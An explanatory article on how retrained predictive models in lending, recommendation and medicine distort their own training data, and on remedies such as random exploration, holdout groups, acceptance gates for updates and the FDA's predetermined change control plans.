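There are still 200 approvals and 30 defaults, but the default rate among rejected applicants is now 20%, not 15%. Someone who had the loan records without the propensities would calculate 15% and have no way to notice the error. The unequal chances also save money, since a flat 2% chance would have meant about 100 approvals from each group and 40 defaults. But they make the interval wider, at about ±7 points instead of ±5.5.

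Small propensities make the estimate more variable. An applicant who would default, and whom the lender approves with probability p, adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of defaults. That is 49 if p is 1 in 50 and 999 if p is 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, the lender would approve only about ten of its 10,000 rejected applicants, and each default among them would raise the estimated default rate by ten percentage points.

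The method fails when an applicant's propensity is zero, because the derivation divides by pᵢ. An applicant who is never approved contributes nothing to the estimate instead of Yᵢ. Suppose the lender's rules exclude 2,000 of the 10,000 people because of court judgments for debt, even from the random draw. If 10% of the other 8,000 would default and 50% of the excluded 2,000 would, the true rate is 18%. The weighted records give an estimate of about 800 defaults. Dividing by 10,000 gives 8%, and dividing by 8,000 gives 10%, which is correct only for people without court judgments. Running the experiment for another ten years would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 18%, because the records would still include no one from the excluded group.

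When a lender applies a fixed threshold, accepted applicants have a propensity of 1 and rejected applicants have a propensity of 0, so the lender has no outcomes from rejected applicants to reweight. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the American lender LendingClub. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The other 86% of applications have no repayment outcome. The inputs also differ between the files for issued loans and rejected applications. For example, an issued loan may show an amount that the credit department had reduced, while a rejected application shows the full amount requested.

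Analysts sometimes estimate propensities from past decisions instead, and give more weight to the accepted borrowers who most resemble rejected applicants. This weighting can't supply outcomes for kinds of borrowers the lender never accepted. Monedo's random sample let Kozodoi and colleagues test the method. When they estimated the model's AUC from accepted borrowers, the typical error was 0.123 without weighting and 0.128 with it.

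### Exploration on websites

A bad recommendation loses a platform only a few clicks, so platforms explore on a much larger scale than lenders. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses KuaiRand, a dataset from a video platform that inserted randomly chosen videos into users' normal recommendations. It contains 893,793 random insertions for 26,998 users, an average of 33 each. The insertions show how people respond to videos the model did not pick.

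The released data don't include each video's position in the list, so an analyst can't tell whether a user disliked a video or never noticed it. They also don't include which video each random one replaced, so nobody outside the company can work out how many views were lost to exploration.

Many platforms use adaptive methods, which explore less as they learn. One is Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws a random value from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw. Items with uncertain click rates sometimes get a high draw, so users see them often enough for the platform to learn how they perform. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a test of Thompson sampling on game thumbnails. Whenever a game got a new thumbnail, the existing system discarded its data on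 the old ones and treated every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If a game had five old thumbnails and one new one, each would then start with about a sixth of the traffic, including any that had already done badly. The new method keeps the old data and aims to give the new thumbnail a chosen share of the traffic at the start.

The test assigned whole games, rather than individual users, to the old or new method. Exploration data are shared within a game, so if a game's users had been split between the methods, each half would have benefited from the other half's click data. A holdout group has the same weakness whenever its data are used to train a model that also serves everyone else.

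Adaptive exploration sends less traffic to unpromising items than a uniform draw does, but it brings back some of the feedback loop. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that caps each item's exploration traffic. Items that seem unlikely to find an audience still get some, in case the model is wrong, but those with better feedback get more. A continuously retrained model helps decide the amounts. If the first few viewers happen to dislike a video, it gets less traffic and so less chance to recover. The platform can correct for this with weights if it logs the propensities and none of them falls to zero.

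### What happens without exploration

*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina et al., ICML 2026) studies an AI system whose developers retrain it "greedily", so it always does what looks best on the data so far and never explores. Users adapt their behaviour to the system, and their prompts convey only part of what they want. The users and the AI have the same aims, so flattery and manipulation play no part.

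The first result is that, in every instance of the model, the system has a positive probability of settling on a poor outcome because it has explored too little. The second is that the system ends up strictly worse than it began in some instances, and these are not just isolated special cases.

A simpler example shows how the first failure can arise. Suppose 60% of users like a chatbot's usual style of answer and 70% would like a new one. The developers try the new style on three users. There is a 22% chance that at most one of them likes it, in which case it would look worse than the usual style. A greedy system would then drop it, and since no more users would see it, no later data could correct the mistake. If the developers kept showing the new style to 1% of users, 10,000 conversations would include about 100 with that style, and they would probably discover the mistake.

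"A positive probability in every instance" means that no version of the problem in this model is safe, but the probability could be tiny. The model is simplified and leaves out conflicts of interest between users and the company, which caused several of the failures with user ratings. The result is therefore good evidence that greedy retraining isn't safe even when users and the company share the same aims, but it doesn't show how often real chatbots get stuck. It has a modest but convincing practical implication, which is that a company that trains only on reactions to its current model should show some users something other than that model's choices.

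### Blind relabelling

For emails, photographs and scans, people can usually tell the right label from the case itself. An organisation can draw a random sample of cases and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. It can then estimate the model's error rate, as long as the labellers are competent and the cases contain enough information to judge. The main expense is the labellers' time.

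The email model from earlier was wrong 10% of the time, but its log showed only 3% errors. If people label 400 random emails, they will find about 40 errors. The interval for the error rate is then roughly 7% to 13%, which is enough to show that the log is wrong. The organisation can also check how many of the 40 errors users had corrected. If it was 12, users catch about 30% of errors. This rate determines how far the model's bias can grow, and it can't be calculated from the log alone. The 400 labels can also serve as training data, but an email used for training can no longer give a fair test of the new model.

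Labellers should not see the model's answer, because it may sway them as it sways users. If the true error rate were 10% and labellers missed half of the errors when they could see the model's label, the measured rate would be 5%, and people would trust it because it came from a human check.

A purely random sample can easily miss rare cases. If one email in 1,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 400 has only about a one in three chance of including any fraud. The organisation can sample suspicious emails more heavily and weight each sampled email by the inverse of its chance of selection. But it also has to sample some emails that the model classifies as harmless, or it will never find the frauds the model misses.

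Relabelling can't supply missing outcomes. No expert can tell from a rejected loan application whether the applicant would have repaid, or from a treated patient's chart what would have happened without treatment.

### Patients served without the model

A hospital can keep a holdout group, a random set of patients for whom doctors don't see the model's prediction. Doctors can give these patients any treatment, but the model doesn't influence their choice. Retraining on this group lets the model estimate the risk under usual care without its influence, which is what doctors normally take a risk score to mean.

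In the sepsis example, only 24% of patients with a score of 40% went into shock, because doctors acted on the alarm. Suppose the hospital withholds the alarm for 100 such patients, and about 40 of them go into shock. The hospital then knows that the score is still right to within about ten percentage points. But about 16 more patients have gone into shock than if it had used the alarm for everybody.

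Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large such a group should be. If n of N patients are in the holdout, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but gives the rest better scores. Because each additional training patient improves the model less, the total cost is lowest at an intermediate holdout size.

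Their example is ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout size is 10,271 women, or 2.6% (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438). They expect 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia in total. The paper gives two values for the risk without a score, 2.2% and 2.35%, which imply that withholding the score would cause about 17 to 32 of these cases. The calculation used synthetic data instead of the original patient records, so anyone running a real programme would have to redo it.

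Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, in a large enough population, using a holdout leads to less harm than either never updating the model or retraining it on everyone. They compare the strategies by excess harm, which is the harm beyond what would remain with a perfect score. If the population grows eightfold, excess harm grows about fourfold with a well-chosen holdout and update schedule, but at least eightfold with the other two strategies. The best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a country four times as large needs a holdout twice as large. The researchers assume that the true risk changes gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care.

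A doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may start to apply the model's reasoning to patients without a score, and the held-out patients' outcomes then no longer reflect care without the model. To prevent this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some clinicians treat only held-out patients.

They also reject the easier option, used in Feng and colleagues' monitoring method, of relying on patients who had a score but went untreated. Whether that option works depends on whether the records contain the reasons doctors left those patients untreated. If they do, the hospital doesn't need to withhold anything. The records might contain those reasons when a blood test automatically triggers a fixed treatment, but probably don't when a general practitioner decides whether to see somebody more often.

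### Randomising wards and predicting under a stated treatment

A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole wards, hospitals or care teams to work with or without a model. It shows whether using the model improves patients' outcomes, which measures of accuracy can't establish, and the groups without the model provide labels it hasn't influenced. The main assumption is that the groups with and without the model would otherwise have had similar results. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial in Wales that introduced a model for emergency admissions into general practice in stages. In this stepped-wedge design, every practice eventually gets the model, at a randomly assigned time.

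Randomising clusters of patients, such as wards, provides less information per patient than randomising individuals, because patients on the same ward resemble each other. With m patients in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. For wards of 100 patients and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is almost 6, so 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 randomised individually. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are expensive and can take several years from planning to publication, by which time the model may need retraining and another trial. A trial is therefore better suited to deciding whether to use a model at all than to checking each monthly update.

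Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend prediction under intervention, which means changing the model to estimate a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, for example the chance of survival with ECMO and the chance without it. A later version can then separate the effect of treatment from changes in the patients.

Such models can use data from ordinary care, with weights. Return to the hospital that gave ECMO to half of its transplant patients, and suppose that doctors preferred to give it to those who were less ill:

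| Patients | Given ECMO | Survivors | Weight | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 less ill | 40 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 50 more ill | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Nine of the 50 treated patients (18%) survived. The weighted estimate is that about 15% of patients would survive if everyone received ECMO. G-computation, an alternative to weighting, fits a model with treatment as one of its inputs, then predicts each patient's outcome as if they had been treated.

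Like the comparison of treated and untreated patients, both methods fail if doctors based treatment decisions on something they didn't record. For instance, if they also withheld ECMO from frail patients, the 15% is too high. Randomised data remove this problem. The method can keep the loop from forming, but once the hospital stops offering ECMO to transplant patients, their propensity is zero and there are no treated patients from whom to estimate survival rates.

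### Who bears the cost

Exploration and holdouts treat some people differently to improve the model for others. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the people treated differently lose.

Chislett and colleagues compare two medical models. Scotland's SPARRA score is only one of many things a general practitioner considers. Withholding it would probably do little harm, and none immediately, so they think a case can be made for a holdout without individual consent. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its predictions every 15 minutes for hospital patients who may need treatment almost at once. They call a holdout for this model a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent, because the patients are too ill to consent freely. Their judgment carries some weight because two of them, Aslett and Liley, also co-wrote the mathematical case for holdouts.

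Doctors' uncertainty about which treatment is better usually justifies a randomised trial, but it doesn't justify a holdout. If the model is known to help, withholding it makes a patient's expected outcome worse, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to keep it up to date. Chislett and colleagues reply that a holdout should be compared with using a model that gets worse. Without a holdout, a hospital must either let the model become outdated or retrain it on distorted records, and both can harm every future patient. This is a strong argument for a holdout with SPARRA, where the loss to each held-out person is small, but a much weaker one for sepsis, where a few identifiable patients might die because the model was withheld.

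The best time to randomise is when a hospital first introduces a model, because nobody yet knows whether it works. Asking for volunteers later could make the retrained model less accurate for groups that seldom take part, since people who volunteer differ from those who don't, although it seems fairer. Randomly assigning whole hospitals gives neighbours the same care but makes care differ between regions.

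A hospital could also set a safety limit and always show predictions above, say, 60%. This protects the patients at greatest risk, but they are never held out, so the hospital learns nothing about them from the holdout. Such limits are often ethically right, but the hospital should then treat the model as unverified above the limit rather than assume that results from lower-risk patients carry over.

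Random approval in credit is easier to defend than withholding an alarm because it gives people something they asked for. But a default can damage a borrower's credit record for years. The title of the Nigerian study reports that instant loans can improve people's well-being, which suggests that lending to people with low scores doesn't always harm them. Those loans were very small, so the argument doesn't extend to a loan that could lead someone to lose their home. A lender can limit the harm by keeping the randomly approved loans small and not pursuing borrowers aggressively. Using rejected applicants' records instead avoids putting anyone in debt but, as Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge, raises privacy questions.

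Random patrols would give a police department crime records that its software had not shaped, and the correction for patrol data requires some patrols everywhere. But people don't apply to be policed, and each patrol can lead to stops and searches of people whom the police had no particular reason to watch. Since patrols will go somewhere in any case, assigning a share of them at random spreads the burden more evenly than sending them all to the districts with the most past records. This argument doesn't justify random stops, because no one should be searched to improve a dataset. Surveys that ask residents about crimes they have experienced are a better first choice, because they cover places the police seldom visit and don't expose anyone to a search.

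A broader objection is that companies already experiment on people without the review that medical research requires. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts this with the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979, which set limits on medical experiments after serious abuses. Bird, Barocas and colleagues raise a related concern in *Exploring or Exploiting?* about systems that choose their own experiments, especially in areas such as health care and transport. For example, an adaptive algorithm might try its riskiest option on the users it has the least data on, without any person's approval.

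These are good reasons for independent review, a cap on possible harm and a rule for stopping early, but weaker reasons for avoiding exploration altogether. Releasing a retrained model to everyone at once is also an experiment on people, and it exposes more of them to any mistake. Without a comparison group, the organisation may never discover the mistake.

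## Testing a retrained model before it replaces the old one

An acceptance gate is a test that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the current one. The criteria are fixed in advance. If the new model is worse, or there is too little evidence to tell, the organisation keeps the old one. Medicine already works roughly this way. According to *AEGIS*, an article on governing medical AI, manufacturers generally lock a model once regulators have authorised it, and any later change needs controlled validation.

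### The steps of a gate

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes a release procedure for a single update, which the first four steps below follow. The other steps are common engineering practice.

1. Developers train and compare as many versions as they like, then choose one candidate and stop changing it.
2. They take test cases that nobody has used to train or choose the candidate.
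3. Before seeing any results, they write down the measures, the subgroups, the largest loss they will tolerate and the error rate they accept.
4. They run both models on the same test cases. If the candidate misses a criterion in any subgroup, the current model stays.
5. The candidate runs beside the current model on live cases, but nobody sees its output.
6. A small, randomly chosen share of users gets the candidate, and the organisation compares their outcomes with everybody else's.
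7. The organisation keeps an exact copy of the old model, with a rule for when to switch back.

Running the retrained model without showing anyone its predictions can reveal a broken data feed or slow responses. Because nobody acts on those predictions, developers can't measure the model's effect on outcomes until the limited release. If that release fails, switching back to the old model doesn't undo loans or treatment decisions already made. The outcomes of the failed release also stay in the records, so developers need to know which model was in use for each case.

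Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the current model and the candidate classify the same 1,000 emails. Both are right on 880 and both are wrong on 60, while only the candidate is right on 35 and only the current model is right on 25. The candidate is one percentage point more accurate, with a standard error of √(35 + 25)/1,000, or about 0.8 points. If each model were tested on a separate sample of 1,000 emails, the standard error would be about 1.3 points. The 95% lower bound on the gain is 1 − 1.645 × 0.8, or about −0.3 points, so the candidate passes if it may be at most one point worse, but fails if it has to be better.

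### Why finding no harm is weak evidence

In a non-inferiority test, an update must be shown to be acceptable before release, and it passes only if the lower bound on its performance is within the tolerated loss. This is safer than releasing every update unless a test finds significant harm, because small tests rarely find significant results, so an organisation that tests less would release more. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an update lowers a score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. This update would be released 56% of the time if only significant harm could block it, and less than 0.1% of the time if it had to pass the non-inferiority test.

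In another simulation, the update harmed one of 32 subgroups, each with 512 test cases. It passed the shortcut in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The loss was 2.2 points, just over the allowed 2, so these figures don't show how often an update that did serious harm would pass. With a single subgroup, the update passed the shortcut in 93% of trials, so checking more subgroups can make the shortcut worse. This is because the usual correction for multiple tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each subgroup, which makes harm harder to detect.

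A non-inferiority test that every subgroup must pass doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons. A harmful update has to pass in the subgroup it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other subgroups there are. But the more subgroups there are, the more often the test rejects good updates. An update with a 95% chance of passing in each of 32 independent subgroups has only a 19% chance of passing in all of them.

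A small test set can cause the gate to reject every update. This happened when Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit, even in runs where further training had raised average accuracy. At a 5% error rate, their cautious formula gives a margin of error of √(2 ln(20)/36), or about 41 percentage points. With a tolerance of 3 points, an update would have had to do about 38 points better than the old model on every digit. An update that performed exactly as well as the old model would need about 6,700 test images per digit to pass.

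### Twenty chances to pass

A gate that works well once can fail when an organisation uses it every month. Suppose a company tests 20 updates that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Testing every update on the same cases adds another problem, because developers learn from the results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who made 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and after a pass made further changes in the same direction. With 100 test cases and a 10% false-pass rate per test, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it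 had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The surest way to test retrained models is to judge each candidate on fresh test labels. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for an image classifier in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. Their first update gained 11.7 points on the images used to choose it and 11.9 on a separate pool, so they installed it. The second gained 0.43 points on the images used to choose it but lost 0.02 on a new draw from the separate pool, so they kept the earlier version.

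An organisation can also spread one error budget over all its updates. One of the schedules that Wu and colleagues describe gives the k-th test a false-pass rate of

δ/[k(k + 1)],

where δ is the total budget. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.05%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever installing an update that isn't an improvement stays below 5%. Failed attempts count too, and the code that runs the tests and tracks the budget has to be out of reach of whatever is being updated.

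A budget for mistaken approvals makes it harder for later improvements to pass. In one calculation, an improvement with a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level had less than a 5% chance as the tenth update tested. In simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistaken approval from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistaken approvals it prevented were of updates with no effect, and in one setting useful approvals fell from 5.4 to 5.0 per run while testing increased by a fifth. A strict budget therefore makes most sense where replacing a model is itself expensive or risky.

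If fresh labels are too expensive, an organisation can reuse a test set with a stronger correction for repeated testing. Each pass or fail may change what the developer tries next, so a series of 15 tests could include any of 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, different tests. Dividing the allowed error rate equally among them leaves very little for each. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead transfer an approved update's share to later tests and account for the similarity between successive models. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average and reached a final AUC of 0.75, while their best method approved 5.5 and reached 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller.

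### Small losses that add up

Quality can also decline when every test result is correct. If an update can pass while being one percentage point worse than the model it replaces, twelve monthly updates can lose a total of 12 points even though each one passes.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for the same effect in medical software. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them rose. They then compared six approval policies:

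- Blind approves everything.
- Fixed never approves an update.
- Reset compares each update with the latest approved version.
- Baseline compares it with the original version.
- BAC compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds.
- BABR makes the same comparisons, but earns more error budget whenever an update is clearly superior.

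In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each proposal. After two approvals, both measures were 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, the proposals alternated between long stretches of improvement and long stretches of deterioration. In a third, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, so most updates were improvements.

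| Policy | Declining proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No better than chance | 71% | 92% |
| Reset | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Baseline | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| BAC | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| BABR | 78% | 80% | 83% |
| Fixed | 79% | 70% | 57% |

Reset, which compares each candidate only with the current version, approved about nine updates when the proposed models were getting worse. Sensitivity and specificity both fell from 79% to 72%, a gradual decline known as bio-creep. Baseline, which compares each candidate with the original, prevented this decline but let the model lose improvements it had made since the start, so it did worse than Reset in the second simulation. An organisation should therefore compare each candidate with both the current version and the original, testing all three on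 the same recent cases because an old score may come from a year with easier cases. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, which is to limit the total loss across all updates, for example to two points.

BAC and BABR remained effective in all three simulations, though they were slow to adopt improvements. When nearly every update was good, approving all of them gave the best results, so the value of testing updates before approval depends on how often they are bad.

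These policies have a serious weakness for organisations that retrain because of drift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated models whose ranking changed over time, so an update that was better during the test could be worse a few months later. In these simulations, BAC had an average sensitivity of 69%, compared with 71% for never updating.

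### BRIDGE and the price of caution

Many teams have no separate test data and accept any update that scores higher on their validation data, which is often the same data they used to choose the update. The best of many candidates usually owes its score partly to chance, so the score is too high an estimate of how the model will perform on new data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a gate for accepting updates that corrects for this using only the labels a team already has.

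In the standard setting, the gate chooses among up to 173 candidate changes to the model, using 1,800 labelled cases divided into three parts. In each of three rounds, it picks the candidate that does best on two parts and measures the gain on the third. It pools the results of the three rounds and randomly resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies. The update passes only if the gain exceeds 0.005 in at least 95% of the resamples. The gate then picks the final candidate using all 1,800 cases, so the installed version may differ slightly from the ones it measured.

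Sunaryono tested the rule on records for 12 clinical tasks, such as predicting deaths in intensive care and identifying people with kidney disease from survey answers. The tasks came from six sources, and each task had 200 trials. To check whether each accepted update was a real improvement, Sunaryono used a large set of cases that had played no part in the decisions. The measure was net benefit, with one correctly flagged patient worth four false alarms.

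| | Accept any higher score | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical updates accepted, out of 2,400 | 2,266 | 1,199 |
| Accepted updates that were no improvement | 453 (20%) | 0 |
| Accepted updates with a gain above 0.005, per 100 decisions | 62.4 | 49.9 |
| The same, on 11 new non-clinical datasets | 59.5 | 24.9 |

On the clinical tasks, BRIDGE blocked all 453 false improvements but also rejected about 300 worthwhile updates. On the new datasets, it blocked 200 of 203 false improvements and rejected about 380 worthwhile updates, almost two for each false improvement it blocked. That may still be a good tradeoff, since a team can resubmit a rejected update when it has more data, but it wouldn't be for a model that is losing accuracy quickly.

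The gate's clinical result of zero false improvements is less general than it appears. All 453 false improvements under the simple rule came from two American health surveys, and the reduction across the six sources was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). When performance was measured by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), only 0.3% of the updates under the simple rule were false improvements, so the gate had almost none to block. Part of the gain came from correcting a decision threshold that didn't suit the measure. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, more than many clinics could handle.

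BRIDGE accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as reserving part of the labels for a final test, with similarly low rates of false improvement. It evaluates each update separately, so a team that uses it every month still needs an error budget and a comparison with the original model. BRIDGE also doesn't address drift after deployment.

### Testing on outcomes from the feedback loop

These methods all assume that the test labels are right. On the email log from earlier, the old model scored 97% and a perfect one would have scored 93%, because on uncorrected emails the log measures only agreement with the old model. More generally, if the old model's error rate is e and users correct a share c of its errors, the log gives these accuracies:

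old model: 1 − ec

perfect model: 1 − e(1 − c)

The perfect model gets the higher score only if users correct more than half of the errors. On 10,000 emails, the gap between 97% and 93% has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the gate would almost certainly reject the perfect model. A larger test would make this mistake even more likely. An exact copy of the old model would do no worse than the old model on any measure.

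A lender's test has a similar gap, because it can't give a candidate credit for approving good borrowers whom the old model refused.

In the sepsis example, the gate would approve a harmful update that switches off the alarm. On the outcomes of treated and untreated patients together, the correct score of 40% has a Brier score of 0.208, and the retrained score of 24% has a better one of 0.182.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget cannot correct contaminated test data. Feng, Emerson and Simon assume representative data. They note that the true answer for a cancer blood test may be impossible to measure, because the test result changes what patients and doctors do. BRIDGE relies on the labels a team already has, so it would have the same problem.

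The remedy is to reserve some outcomes from outside the loop for testing, such as blindly relabelled emails, randomly approved loans or patients treated without the model. This makes frequent retraining expensive. A lender that tests each monthly update on 500 new random loans needs 6,000 a year, which would cost $480,000 at the illustrative loss of $80 a loan calculated for Monedo's sample. Updating quarterly would cut the cost to $160,000 and give a bad update four chances a year to pass the test instead of twelve.

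### When human approval adds a check

Many organisations also require a person to approve each update. The usual reason, given by an interviewee in *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk*, is that if a medical device keeps changing without human intervention, nobody can check what it is doing or understand why its answers changed. That is a good argument for having a reviewer, but none of the studies above measured how often reviewers catch bad updates.

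Requiring a reviewer's approval helps when the reviewer has evidence that the automatic test lacks. For example, someone who knew that Vanderbilt had started using its suicide-risk model on far more patients could have stopped an unnecessary retraining. A reviewer who sees only the test's report, like the manager who saw only a 1.4% bad-loan rate, has little basis for disagreeing.

Reviewers can get independent evidence with less labeling by focusing on cases where the two models disagree, as in a method that Sunaryono cites. Suppose two spam filters give different answers on 2% of emails. A random sample of 10,000 emails would then contain about 200 disagreements. If reviewers label only those 200, without knowing which filter gave which answer, they learn as much about the difference in accuracy as they would from labeling all 10,000. If the new filter is right on 80 and the old one on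 120, the new one is about 0.4 percentage points less accurate overall, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop a release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. An organisation can guard against this by deciding in advance that a reviewer's concern blocks the release until somebody has investigated it.

Finally, reviewers need time. Cursor releases new checkpoints of its coding model as often as every five hours. At that pace, reviewers would have more than 30 approvals a week, too many to examine properly. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest letting an automatic policy approve routine updates, with a thorough expert review every couple of years, because no automatic policy they studied could control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. This is sensible for a model with little influence on its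 own labels, but two years is far too long for a sepsis alarm, which a single retraining can switch off.

A long record of approvals doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, since they may have seen only good updates. An organisation can test this by occasionally submitting a version it has deliberately made worse and checking whether anyone rejects it.

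## Documented pipelines and the law on retraining

An acceptance gate gives little protection if the organisation running it can relax the criteria whenever an update it favours fails. One safeguard is for an outside body to approve the criteria before retraining begins. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers this arrangement to medical device manufacturers and has published an unusually detailed design for it.

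### The FDA's plan for changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, so a company that updates its model every quarter might need four applications a year. Since December 2022, US law has provided an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar recorded in *Final Guidance* (2025).

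FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The agency's website now lists FDA's August 2025 version as final, with the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
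- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and considers the cumulative effect of all of them.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original's. If the new version passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new version can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contained no method for testing that claim.

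The modification protocol has four components. In the first, data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the model's developers. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If the manufacturer plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks what will stop developers from learning too much about that data.

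The second component, retraining practices, covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining. The FDA's examples of triggers are a certain amount of new data, observed drift and a fixed interval. None of them requires first checking whether the device caused the drift.

Each new version must pass a performance evaluation before release. The manufacturer sets the measures, statistical tests and pass criteria in advance, then compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original guards against small losses in performance that add up across versions. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failure must record it and must not release the change.

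As an exception to this rule, the manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if, for example, a server crashed during testing. But a manufacturer that finds an excuse for every failure gets extra chances to pass by luck. An inspector can notice this if the record of failures is complete.

In the last component, update procedures, the manufacturer explains how it will release the new version to hospitals, what it will tell users about changes in performance, and how it will track harm to patients after each update. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

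The FDA does not intend to review again the changes a manufacturer makes under an authorised plan. The manufacturer applies the gate to its own product, and the FDA relies on record-keeping and penalties. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction. The plan is therefore more binding than a company's promise to itself, although enforcement depends on somebody discovering the departure.

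The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which software installs updates without human approval, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much such updates can change the software. A plan may let versions differ between hospitals. Local versions can suit local patients better, but if a model learns only from the hospital that uses it, that hospital's response to the model's alarms affects all of its new labels.

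### Outcomes the device has changed

The guidance does not specifically discuss outcomes that a device changes by prompting treatment, but two questions in its appendix are related. One is whether retraining could introduce bias. The other concerns the reference standard, the best available way of determining the right answer for each patient. The FDA asks whether any errors in the standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur in the same cases.

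The second question is useful when labellers have seen the device's output and copied its mistakes. It doesn't help with the sepsis alarm, where the labels correctly record that the treated patients avoided shock.

The FDA's example of the intensive-care alarm shows how an update could pass and still do harm. Suppose the manufacturer counts an alarm as false if the patient then remains stable. The original model sounds an alarm for 100 patients with condition A and 100 with condition B, and 40 in each group would become unstable without treatment. Prompt treatment prevents 36 of the 40 cases in group A but none in group B. A model retrained on these records learns to stay silent for group A:

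| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 200 | 100 |
| False alarms according to the records | 156 | 60 |
| Recorded cases caught | 44 of 44 | 40 of 44 (91%) |
| Cases caught if nobody received treatment | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The retrained model cuts recorded false alarms by 62% and lowers sensitivity by 9 points. If the agreed margin is 10 points, it will pass a test large enough to measure these rates precisely. In use, it would let 36 more patients in group A become unstable. Comparing it with the original device doesn't reveal the problem, because the test uses the same distorted records for both.

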